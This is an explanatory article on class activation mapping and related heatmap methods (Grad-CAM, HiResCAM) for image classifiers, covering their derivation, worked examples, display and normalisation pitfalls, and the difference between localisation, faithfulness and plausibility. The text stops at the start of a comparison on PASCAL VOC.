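# Class activation mapping: how heatmaps from global pooling locate objects and explain image classifiers

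## How an image classifier turns pixels into a class score

Class activation mapping produces a heatmap from an image classifier. The heatmap is a coloured overlay on a photograph, marking the regions that raised the classifier's score for one class, such as "dog" or "train". Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced the technique in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) for convolutional neural networks, the standard design for image recognition at the time. People use the heatmaps to locate objects with a model trained only on labels for whole pictures, without boxes or outlines, and to explain why the model gave its answer. Both uses depend on how a classifier gets from pixels to an answer, especially on its last few steps.

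### From pixels to feature maps

To a computer, a colour photograph is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes these grids through a series of layers. The basic operation, convolution, uses a filter, which is a small block of weights that the network learns during training. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter by a fixed step and repeats the sum until it has covered the image. The result is a new grid of numbers, with high values wherever the patch matched the filter's pattern. This grid is a feature map. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write its value at position $(i,j)$ as

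$$f_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k^T x_{i,j},\, 0)$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is the patch centred on that position, $w_k$ holds the weights of filter number $k$, and the maximum with zero replaces negative results by zero. Each filter produces its own map, and the maps of one layer are its channels. The next layer takes the whole stack of channels as its input and convolves again.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) gives the sizes for a typical network of the period. The input is a crop of 224 × 224 pixels. The first layer has 96 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, which move two pixels at a time. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, again moving two cells at a time, which leaves 96 maps of 55 × 55 cells. By the end of the fifth layer there are 256 maps of 6 × 6 cells, which cover more patterns but give less detail about where each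 one appears.

The receptive field of a cell is the part of the original image that can affect its value. In the first layer of this network, it measures 7 × 7 pixels. After the pooling step it measures 11 × 11, because three filter positions two pixels apart span 11 pixels, and it keeps growing with each layer. Later filters can therefore respond to larger things. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole keyboards and dogs in the fifth. One map in the fifth layer responded to the grass in the background of its pictures and not to the objects in front. The network learns from one label per picture, so it can learn a filter for grass if grass helps to predict the label.

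The last grid is coarse. Zhou and colleagues removed several layers from VGGnet, GoogLeNet and AlexNet to make it finer for their heatmaps, which gave 14 × 14 cells for the first two networks and 13 × 13 for AlexNet. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell in a 14 × 14 grid corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels. The unmodified GoogLeNet ends with 7 × 7 cells, or blocks of 32 × 32 pixels. A heatmap made from such a grid has no finer detail than these blocks, however smooth it looks after enlargement. A cell's receptive field is usually much larger than its block, so the cause of a high value may lie outside the block.

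### Class scores and softmax

From the last feature maps the network computes one number for each class it knows. This is the class score, also called a logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(S_{c'})}$$

Suppose a network with three classes gives "dog" a score of 5, "cat" 3 and "train" 1. Softmax then gives "dog" a probability of about 87%. If only the score for "cat" changes, falling from 3 to 1, the probability of "dog" rises to about 96%, although the evidence for a dog is the same. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the class score when they generated images to show what a network had learned about a class. Maximising the probability could have worked by lowering the scores of other classes.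 Class activation maps also explain the class score, so reading one as an explanation of the probability assumes a comparison with other classes that the map does not contain.

### Flattening or averaging the last maps

Convolutional networks have classically ended in one of two ways. The older design flattens the last feature maps into one long list of numbers and feeds it to fully connected layers, where every output has a separate weight for every input. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the list has 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 entries. The weights take up a lot of memory. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of VGG-11, a fairly simple network whose first fully connected layer needs a matrix of 25,088 × 4,096 weights, almost 400 MB. Position still affects the result, since each cell has its own place in the list, but the fully connected layers mix all the cells and channels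 together several times, so no single weight connects a feature map to a class.

Global average pooling replaces each feature map by the average of its values. A map of 14 × 14 cells becomes one number, which records how strongly a pattern occurs in the picture and nothing about where. In the version that matters for class activation mapping, one linear layer follows:

$$F_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y), \qquad S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

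Here $N$ is the number of cells, $F_k$ is the average of map $k$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. Zhou and colleagues use a sum instead of the average, which only changes the scale of the weights, and set the constant term to zero because it hardly affected accuracy. With 1,024 maps and 1,000 classes, as in their networks, this layer has about a million weights, compared with more than a hundred million in the VGG-11 matrix. Each weight is how much a pattern counts for or against a class. Class activation mapping applies the same weights to the maps before averaging removes the positions.

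Lin and colleagues introduced global average pooling mainly to regularise training, which means keeping a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training pictures and then failing on new ones. Fully connected layers are prone to this, while an average has no weights to fit. The usual remedy was dropout, which sets a random half of the values to zero at each training step. They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, changing only the end of their network. The error was 11.59% with a fully connected layer, 10.88% with a fully connected layer and dropout, and 10.41% with global average pooling. In a more conventional network, pooling cut the error from 17.56% to 16.46%, less than dropout, which cut it to 15.99%.

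"Network in Network" lists interpretability among the advantages of global average pooling. In its design, the last convolutional layer produces exactly one map per class, and the average of each map goes straight into softmax with no linear layer in between. A person can therefore read the map for "car" as a picture of where the network found evidence of a car. The paper shows such maps for some test images and notes that the highest values fall roughly on the object. It tests how pooling affects classification error but does not measure how well the maps locate objects.

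A network designed with a different ending loses some accuracy when it is changed to end in global average pooling. Zhou and colleagues measured how often the correct class was missing from a network's top five predictions. This error rose from 11.4% to 12.2% for VGGnet and from 19.5% to 26.3% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet brought its error back down to 20.9%.

### Gradients and occlusion

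Researchers had ways to trace an answer back to the pixels before class activation mapping, and these work with either ending. Simonyan and colleagues used the input gradient. For a given image and class, they computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel,

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

which tells how much the score would change if that pixel in the image $I_0$ changed very slightly. A large value, positive or negative, marks a pixel to which the score is sensitive. Each pixel has three colour values, so they kept the largest of the three magnitudes and drew the result as a map. The calculation is quick, since it needs only one backward pass through the network, the same operation that computes the corrections during training. Its weakness lies in the words "very slightly". The network is far from linear, and the derivative describes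 it only in the immediate neighbourhood of one image. How the score would change if the whole object vanished is a different matter.

Occlusion tests larger changes directly. To find out whether a classifier identifies the object or merely uses its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, while the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. A feature map can therefore be strongly active without mattering for the class, which is why the output weights are needed. Occlusion is slow because each position requires a new run of the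 network. Because Zeiler and Fergus recorded probabilities, a drop can also mean that another class's score rose.

### Measuring whether a map finds the object

To measure how well a map locates an object, researchers turn it into a region or a box and compare that with one drawn by a person. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for regions that do not overlap. IoU can be low even when a box is only a few pixels off. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an object of 10 × 10 pixels inside a predicted box of 20 × 20. The box is off by only about five pixels in each dimension, but its IoU is 100/400 = 0.25.

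Their paper describes the competition that supplied the standard test. In its localisation task, which began in 2011, an algorithm receives a photograph from one of 1,000 classes and may return five guesses, each consisting of a class and a box. It succeeds if at least one guess has the right class and a box whose IoU with an object of that class exceeds 0.5. The error is the share of photographs on which it fails. It reflects both recognition and localisation, since a wrong class counts as a failure however good the box. Simonyan and colleagues entered their gradient maps in 2013 and reached an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained on boxes. They suspected that a map might mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so instead of just thresholding it, they used it as a seed for a segmentation program that extended the region to areas of similar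 colour.

Russakovsky and colleagues write that the organisers added the task to test whether algorithms learn the appearance of the object "rather than its image context". A correctly placed box is only indirect evidence of this, as the example of trains shows.

### The train and the tracks

Photographs of trains nearly always contain tracks. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, pointed out that a model cannot learn to distinguish trains from tracks using labels for whole pictures, because the label "train" fits the tracks just as well. They grouped the features behind the class activation maps of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and had a person mark which groups belonged to the object. In 182 classes, at least one group did not belong to the object. When they removed such groups, the success rate for speedboats rose from 42%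 to 80%.

Railway tracks account for only part of the error in class activation maps of trains. In *Railroad is not a Train*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) measured the maps on pictures containing both trains and tracks, and found an IoU of 52.9% with the train's true outline. For every 100 train pixels the maps labelled correctly, they also labelled 11 railway pixels as train. An IoU of 52.9% implies about 89 wrong or missing pixels per 100 correct ones, so most of the error seems to come from elsewhere, such as parts of the train that the maps left out.

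Some classifiers have relied on the tracks. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, report that a winning entry in PASCAL VOC, another image recognition competition, recognised trains by the rails, boats by the water and horses by a copyright mark. The model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type than the convolutional network. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, confirmed the horse result by experiment. Cutting the mark out of horse pictures weakened the model's decision considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the mark from horse pictures hardly affected a neural network with similarly high accuracy on the same data.

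If a classifier recognises trains only by the tracks, a heatmap that highlights the tracks and leaves the train dark correctly shows what the classifier relies on, but it does not locate the train.

- Does it show where the train is? No, and its IoU with the train will be poor. This is the question of localisation.
- Does it show what the model's output depended on? Yes, exactly. This is faithfulness.
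- Does it look right to a person? Probably not to someone who expects to see the train highlighted. This is plausibility.

The last two terms are common in research on explanations, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, warns against confusing them. They are easy to confuse in work on images because researchers often measure plausibility and localisation the same way. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes scores that count how many of the important pixels fall inside a region that a person has drawn around the object. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses IoU to compare heatmaps of synthetic breast scans with the known position of the lesion, and includes the result in a plausibility score. Neither kind of score tests what the model used.

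A second heatmap for the same classifier might cover the train and leave the tracks dark. It would score well on IoU and convince most people, but it would hide the model's reliance on the tracks. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Someone who trusted this heatmap would have no reason to test the classifier on a photograph of empty track.

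## The class activation map as a decomposition of the class score

Zhou and colleagues posted their paper in December 2015 and published it at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, in June 2016. Their method uses a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. The class score in such a network is a weighted sum of pooled feature maps, and each pooled value is a sum over positions. Taking the weighted sum over feature maps first gives one number for each position, and these numbers form the class activation map.

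### Swapping the two sums

Zhou and colleagues pool each feature map by adding up its cells, so the class score is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

A weight multiplies every cell of its feature map equally, so it can move inside the sum over positions, and the two sums can then change places:

$$S_c = \sum_{x,y} \Big( \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y) \Big)$$

The sum in brackets is the map:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y), \qquad S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)$$

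Each cell of the class activation map is the sum of the feature map values at that position, each multiplied by its map's weight for the class. In their networks with 14 × 14 maps, each of the 196 cells is a sum of 1,024 products. The weights are the same in every cell, so cells differ only in their feature values. Computing the map requires no further training and only one run of the network per image.

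The swap works because the score is computed from the last feature maps using only addition and multiplication by constants. With max pooling, which keeps only the highest value of each feature map, the cells of $M_c$ would generally not add up to the score. The same is true of a network with several fully connected layers and a nonlinear step between them.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, obtained the same map by reordering the layers. They apply the class weights to each cell with a 1 × 1 convolution, then average the results. With identical weights, the two networks produce the same score and map. When Zhang and colleagues trained both versions, the maps differed slightly, which they attributed to randomness in training. The reordered network computes the map before the score, so a training procedure can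 use the map. *Bridging the Gap between Model Explanations in Partially Annotated Multi-label Classification* (2023) uses this version and treats each cell's value as an attribution score, meaning the cell's contribution to the class score.

With average pooling over $N$ cells, the score is the mean of the map instead of its total:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)$$

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, use the average and note that the constant factor disappears when software rescales the map for display.

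Most linear layers add a constant bias $b_c$ to the score of each class, which depends on neither the image nor the position within it. Zhou and colleagues set this bias to zero. If a network keeps its bias, the cells average to $S_c - b_c$, which Draelos and Carin describe as the input-specific part of the score. The code of MONAI, a software library for medical imaging, instead applies the whole final layer, including any bias, at every cell. The cells then average to the full score, but each includes the constant. Adding the bias shifts all cells by the same amount, so the pattern stays the same, but it can make a negative cell positive, which affects the heatmap if negative cells are hidden.

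### A worked example

Suppose the last layer has only two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, and the network uses average pooling without a bias:

$$f_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first pattern occurs strongly in the top left corner, and the second occurs more weakly along the bottom. Both maps have an average of 1, so their pooled values do not distinguish a strong local response from a weaker one over a larger area.

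The weights for "dog" are 3 and −1. The score is therefore 3 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 2, and the map is

$$M_{\text{dog}} = 3f_1 - f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 0 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The map's cells add up to 8, and dividing by 4 gives the score, 2. The top left corner is evidence for a dog and the bottom row is evidence against one.

For "cat" the weights are 1 and 2. The score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and the map is

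$$M_{\text{cat}} = f_1 + 2f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

These cells add up to 12 and average 3. If these are the only two classes, the network gives "cat" a probability of about 73%, although the highest cell in the dog map is three times as high as any cell in the cat map. The top left corner supports both classes. Each class has its own map of the same picture. In a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

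A bias of 1 for "dog" would raise the score to 3. Under MONAI's approach, the dog map would become 13 and 1 in the top row and −1 in both cells of the bottom row. The top right cell would then count slightly in favour of a dog, even though neither pattern occurs there.

### What the sum establishes

The derivation proves that the class score of such a network, apart from any bias, is exactly the sum or average of one contribution from each cell of the last convolutional layer. This holds for every image and class. Setting all the features in one cell to zero, while leaving the other cells unchanged, therefore removes exactly that cell's contribution from the score. In the example, erasing the top left cell lowers the dog score by 12/4 = 3, from 2 to −1.

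A map can add up to the score without being informative. A map with the value 2 in all four cells also averages 2, but it doesn't show where the evidence for a dog is. The class activation map is more informative because each cell's value comes only from the features in that cell.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that $M_c(x,y)$ indicates the importance of the activation at position $(x,y)$, which follows from the algebra. They also make a stronger claim, that the method can highlight "exactly which regions of an image are important for discrimination". In the published abstract, they add that the representation exposes the network's "implicit attention". These claims are about the image, but the sum is over cells of the last layer. They connect the cells to the image by expecting, based on earlier research, that each filter responds to some visual pattern within its receptive field. Because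 receptive fields extend well beyond a cell's own block, painting over the top left quarter of the photograph may change all four cells, and the dog score need not fall by 3.

The map also doesn't show how much each feature contributes to a cell's value. A zero can mean that no relevant pattern occurs there, or that evidence for and against the class cancels out. If both features were active in one cell, with values of 2 and 6, the dog weights would give 3 × 2 − 6 = 0, the same as for an empty cell. The algebra also doesn't show whether a pattern belongs to the object, like the carriages of a train, or to its surroundings, like the tracks.

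### From numbers to a coloured overlay

The grid of numbers adds up to the score, but people rarely see it. What they see is a coloured picture, and software usually makes it in four steps, with some variation in the order: it removes negative values, rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1, enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and assigns colours. Clipping and rescaling have this effect on the example:

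| Stage | Dog map (top row; bottom row) | Average | Cat map (top row; bottom row) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 12, 0; −2, −2 | 2 | 4, 0; 4, 4 | 3 |
| Negative values set to zero | 12, 0; 0, 0 | 3 | 4, 0; 4, 4 | 3 |
| Divided by the highest value | 1, 0; 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1, 0; 1, 1 | 0.75 |

Clipping discards the evidence against the class. The clipped dog map averages 3 while the dog score is 2, so the map is no longer a decomposition of the score. The two clipped maps have the same average, although the network gives "cat" the higher score. A viewer cannot distinguish the bottom row, which lowers the dog score, from the top right cell, which has no effect on it. Draelos and Carin defend clipping as a way to make the regions positively associated with a class easy to see, but it hides the regions that lower a score, which a viewer needs to see to understand why the score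 is low.

Rescaling discards the size of the values. If every feature in the example were a hundred times weaker, the dog score would be 0.02 and the overlay would look the same. When software scales each heatmap separately, the colors therefore can't be used to compare the size of values between images or between classes. A deep red spot marks the highest value in its own map, whether that value is large or tiny. Using one scale for a whole set of images would preserve the comparison between them, but images with weak responses would look almost dark.

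The way software rescales affects the pattern as well. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, compared two common methods. The original class activation maps used max normalisation, which divides by the highest value. Many later methods used min-max normalisation, which subtracts the lowest value first:

$$M' = \frac{M - \min(M)}{\max(M) - \min(M)}$$

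Min-max normalisation avoids clipping but shifts the zero point. In the dog map, the two cells with −2 become 0 and the empty cell becomes 2/14, or about 0.14, so a cell with no evidence looks as if it contains weak evidence for a dog. A cell with an extremely low value makes this much worse. If one of the −2 cells were −36 instead, the empty cell would rise to 0.75 and the remaining −2 cell to about 0.71. Three quarters of the picture would then look warm, even though the class score had dropped to −6.5.

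Kim and colleagues found such extremely low cells in many images, where the box drawn around the bright area often covered almost the whole picture. They therefore subtract a low percentile of the values instead of the minimum. On photographs of birds, this raised the average box accuracy of ordinary class activation maps across three networks from 61.1% to 64.3%, without changing the networks. On the OpenImages dataset, dividing by the maximum worked better than their method. The choice of scaling is therefore a source of error separate from anything the classifier has learned.

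Enlarging the grid hides its coarseness, because linear interpolation fills the space between the centres of neighbouring cells with values that the network never computed. Draelos and Carin consider enlargement acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships, so a cell in the top left corner corresponds mainly to the top left of the picture. The outline of a bright patch depends on whether the software enlarges the grid before or after clipping negative values to zero. Between a cell with a value of 12 and a neighbour with −2, the patch ends about 86% of the way across if the software enlarges first, but extends to the neighbour's centre if it clips first.

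Colouring the map removes its numerical values. *CAM实践* ("CAM in practice"), a Chinese tutorial for the programming library PyTorch, provides a typical script. The script resizes the map to fit the photograph, applies the jet colour scale, which runs from blue through green and yellow to red, and adds 30% of the coloured map to 50% of the photograph. Each pixel's colour then depends on the photograph as well as the map, so nobody can read the map's values from the overlay. Blue covers both irrelevant regions and regions that count against the class.

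These steps vary between programs. By default, MONAI clips the maps it makes with Grad-CAM, a later method that takes its weights from gradients, but not ordinary class activation maps. MONAI's default scaling also turns the highest value into 0 and the lowest into 1, so the jet scale would show the strongest evidence in blue. An overlay can therefore mislead readers if its scaling isn't described, even when the underlying map is correct.

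### Weights from a different classifier

The derivation applies to any weighted sum of pooled features, so the weights need not come from the network's own last layer. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) for other tasks on the pooled features of their modified GoogLeNet, which had learned to recognise objects. A linear SVM also scores an image by a weighted sum of its features, so its weights can replace $w_k^c$ in the formula for the map without any change to the convolutional layers.

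The features transferred well by the standards of the time. On SUN397, which covers 397 kinds of scene, the SVM was 51.3% accurate, compared with 42.6% for features from a fully connected layer of AlexNet. On Stanford Action40, which contains photographs of 40 human activities, the figures were 70.6% and 54.9%. The unmodified GoogLeNet did slightly better on both. In sample pictures, the maps highlighted the mop for "cleaning the floor" and the pan and bowl for "cooking". Cropping bird photographs to the highlighted area and retraining raised the accuracy of species recognition from 63.0% to 67.8%, so these regions contained information that helped distinguish species.

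The formula also works on data other than images. In *Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks*, Lu, Costard and colleagues (2020) applied it to electrical recordings from rat brains. Their network classifies five-second segments by whether they come from before a stimulation that causes epilepsy, from the early period after it, or from a later period before the first seizure. Since the signal's only dimension is time, the map marks moments in the recording.

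### Typical objects, phrases and text

Zhou and colleagues also used the maps to find out what images of one kind have in common. For the first of these experiments they took 4,675 pictures of ten kinds of scene, in which people had outlined and named all the objects. They trained an SVM for each kind of scene, computed the maps and counted which objects most often overlapped with the high values. Zhou and colleagues give the results for two scenes next to the objects that simply occur most often:

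| Scene | Most frequent objects | Objects that most often overlap with high values |
|---|---|---|
| Dining room | wall, chair, floor, table, ceiling, window | table, chair, chandelier, plate, vase, flowers |
| Bathroom | wall, floor, sink, faucet, mirror, bathtub | sink, faucet, countertop, toilet, bathtub, towel |

Walls appear in 99% of the dining rooms and in all the bathrooms, so they are useless for telling the two apart. The right-hand column leaves them out and lists chandeliers and towels instead. The weights are larger for features that separate one class from the others, so the maps highlight those features. Overlap is a rough measure, though, because plates and vases stand on tables, and a coarse cell that covers a plate also covers part of the table. Zhou and colleagues did not remove objects from the pictures to see whether the score fell.

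In the second experiment, the class was a phrase, such as "mirror in lake" or "view out of window". The positive examples were images with the phrase in their captions, and the negative examples were random images whose captions had none of its words. In the third, they built a text detector from 350 Google Street View images that contained text, with random outdoor scenes from the SUN dataset as negative examples. The maps in the published examples highlight the text, although nobody had marked where it was. They also applied the method to a simple system that answers questions about pictures, and the maps they show highlight regions relevant to its answers.

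The evidence from these experiments consists of selected pictures. Zhou and colleagues did not split the data into training and test sets, because they wanted to discover patterns rather than measure performance, and they report no score for how accurately the maps find text. The text detector's positive and negative examples also come from different collections, so anything typical of Street View, such as shop fronts or the look of the camera images, could help to separate them. The sample maps suggest that text played a part, but they don't rule out other features.

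### Ranking the filters for a class

The output weights can also be used without a map. Zhou and colleagues ranked the last layer's filters by their weight for a class and called the highest ones class-specific units. To see what each unit detects, they collected the images that activated it most and used an estimate of its receptive field to cut out the region responsible. They did this for two versions of AlexNet, one trained on objects and the other on scenes. Filters for dogs' faces and body fur ranked high for "Lakeland terrier", filters for sofas, tables and fireplaces ranked high for "living room", and filters for blackboards, chairs and tables ranked high for "classroom".

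Zhou and colleagues infer that the network learns a "bag of words", in which each filter is a word and the class depends on which words occur. This is literally true of the final step, because pooling discards the arrangement of the patterns. Earlier layers can still respond to arrangement within a receptive field, so a single "word" may be a whole face with its parts in the right places. How closely each filter corresponds to one thing is an empirical question, and the published figure shows only the top three filters for three classes per network.

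How much a filter contributes to a particular answer depends on both its weight and its activation. Draelos and Carin compare the final layer to ordinary regression, where the coefficients describe the model in general and each coefficient multiplied by its input explains a single prediction. The corresponding product here is $w_k^c F_k$. If the second pattern in the example were absent from a picture, its weight for "dog" would still be −1, but its contribution would be zero. The weights also depend on the scale of the features. A filter whose values are ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so it would rank lower by weight.

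## Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and other ways to weight the feature maps

Class activation mapping requires a network with one output weight for each feature map and class. Many networks in use in 2016 had no such weights. VGG-16 and AlexNet ended in several fully connected layers, and networks that captioned pictures or answered questions about them combined the image features with a language model. To get class activation maps from VGG-16, researchers had to replace its last layers and retrain it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) reported in *Grad-CAM* that this raised the share of photographs whose top prediction was wrong from 30.38% to 33.40%.

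They left the network as it was and looked for another source of weights. Many later methods did the same, so most heatmaps in this family have one general form:

$$L_c(x,y) = \max\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c\, f_k(x,y),\; 0\Big)$$

As before, $f_k$ is feature map $k$. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is how much that map matters for class $c$. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers and concludes that most differ in how they estimate $\alpha_k^c$, which layer they take the feature maps from and how they evaluate the result.

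Some methods change the target instead. Finer-CAM explains why one class scores higher than a similar one, which the map of a single class doesn't show. In a pooled network, the map for the difference between two scores is the difference between the two maps. In the earlier example, where the dog score was 2 and the cat score was 3, subtracting the cat map from the dog map gives 8 and 0 in the top row and −6 in both cells of the bottom row. These values average −1, the difference between the scores.

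### Grad-CAM: averaged gradients as weights

In a weighted sum, the weight on each variable is the derivative of the sum with respect to that variable. If the score is $3F_1 - F_2$, a small increase in $F_1$ raises the score by three times as much. A network with several fully connected layers has no single weight per feature map, but its score still has a derivative with respect to every cell of every map. Grad-CAM uses these derivatives in place of the weights.

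The network first runs on the image as usual and computes the class score $S_c$. A backward pass from the score to the chosen convolutional layer, usually the last, then gives a gradient for every cell:

$$g_k^c(x,y) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}$$

The weight of a feature map is the average of its gradients over all $N$ cells:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} g_k^c(x,y)$$

Adding up the weighted feature maps and setting negative values to zero gives the Grad-CAM map. The backward pass can stop at the last convolutional layer, so the method takes little computation. Selvaraju and colleagues estimate that it is typically ten times more efficient than methods that classify many altered copies of the image. They describe the weights as a "partial linearization" of the layers after the feature maps. The linearization approximates those layers with a weighted sum that uses the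 same weight for every cell of a map and holds only near the current feature values.

For a pooled network, the approximation is exact. Each cell has weight $1/N$ in its map's average, so the derivative of the score with respect to any cell of map $k$ is $w_k^c/N$. Averaging these identical gradients gives $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/N$. Before clipping, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the class activation map divided by $N$, a factor that disappears when software rescales the map. In the dog example, the output weights 3 and −1 become 0.75 and −0.25, and the map becomes 3 and 0 in the top row and −0.5 in both cells of the bottom row. The four cells add up to 2, the dog score.

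Selvaraju and colleagues clip negative values because they want only features with a positive influence on the class, and they expect negative cells to belong to other objects in the picture. Leaving out this step raised the localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%. Such a large effect is surprising, because they drew each box around the cells above 15% of the map's maximum, and negative cells fall below that threshold with or without clipping. The difference may therefore come from how they rescaled the unclipped maps, which can shift the zero point. They also tried using the absolute value of each gradient, which treats evidence against a class as evidence for it. This lowered the error slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%, although the maps looked a bit worse. As they point out, most ImageNet photographs show only one class, so the test hardly penalises a map for confusing classes.

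The target can be any differentiable output, such as a class score or the probability of a caption. When a network was asked the colour of a fire hydrant in a picture, the map for the answer "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap. Reversing the sign of the gradients gives a map of the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class.

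A heatmap can look convincing even for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a picture of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still marked the right animals, which they present as evidence of robustness. The maps are useful for locating the animals, but the dog's heatmap alone doesn't show that the network classified the picture as "airliner".

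Grad-CAM implementations don't all compute the same thing. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that some differentiate the probability instead of the class score, which is easier when a third party supplies the model. The resulting maps also depend on the scores of the other classes. Other implementations average only the positive gradients.

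### HiResCAM: a separate weight for each cell

Averaging the gradients loses information when the same pattern matters more in one place than in another. Draelos and Carin's method, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each feature value by the gradient in the same cell and then adds up the feature maps:

$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k g_k^c(x,y)\, f_k(x,y)$$

For a network whose last feature maps go straight into one fully connected layer, Draelos and Carin prove that this map shows exactly how the score arises. Without pooling, each cell of each feature map has its own output weight, and the score is

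$$S_c = \sum_k \sum_{x,y} w_k^c(x,y)\, f_k(x,y) + b_c$$

The derivative with respect to a cell is that cell's weight, so $g_k^c(x,y) = w_k^c(x,y)$. Putting this into the formula for the map gives

$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c(x,y)\, f_k(x,y), \qquad \sum_{x,y} H_c(x,y) = S_c - b_c$$

Each cell of the map is the sum of the score's terms from its position, so setting the features there to zero lowers the score by exactly the cell's value. In the special case of a network with global average pooling, all the cells of a feature map share the weight $w_k^c/N$, and HiResCAM reduces to the class activation map.

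Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights of a feature map's cells with their average. The smallest example where this matters is a single feature map with two cells, each with the value 2. The output weights are 3 and 0 and there is no bias, so the score is 3 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 6.

| | First cell | Second cell | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 2 | 2 | |
| Output weight, which equals the gradient | 3 | 0 | |
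| Grad-CAM (average gradient 1.5) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| HiResCAM | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Erasing the second cell leaves the score at 6, while erasing the first reduces it to 0. Only the HiResCAM map reflects this, although both the HiResCAM and Grad-CAM maps add up to the score.

Grad-CAM can also get the sign wrong. If the weights were 3 and −1 and both feature values were 2, the score would be 4 and HiResCAM would give 6 and −2. Grad-CAM would give 2 and 2, so a cell that lowers the score would look like evidence for the class. The values in a Grad-CAM map also don't always add up to the score. With the original weights of 3 and 0 and feature values of 2 and 1, the score is still 6, but Grad-CAM gives 3 and 1.5, a total of 4.5.

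This happens because each feature map gets a single weight. Multiplying a map by one number can strengthen, weaken or invert the whole map, but it can't change the pattern inside it. Any method that uses one weight per feature map will therefore give both cells in the table the same value, however the weight is calculated.

How much HiResCAM improves on Grad-CAM depends on the network. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end in global average pooling and one linear layer, so class activation mapping, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all produce the same picture at the last convolutional layer. For networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to highlight only the locations the network used. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with that guarantee for arbitrary networks. Where trustworthy explanations matter, they recommend a network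 that ends in a single fully connected layer, with or without pooling before it.

The HiResCAM paper describes the method as guaranteed to highlight only the locations the model used. As with class activation maps, these locations are cells of the last feature maps, not the image pixels beneath them in the overlay.

### How different the two maps are in practice

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlines of objects in 20 classes. They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer without global pooling, because the two methods would otherwise have produced identical maps. They trained the networks on 7,087 images, using only whole-image labels, and compared the maps on 1,449 others.

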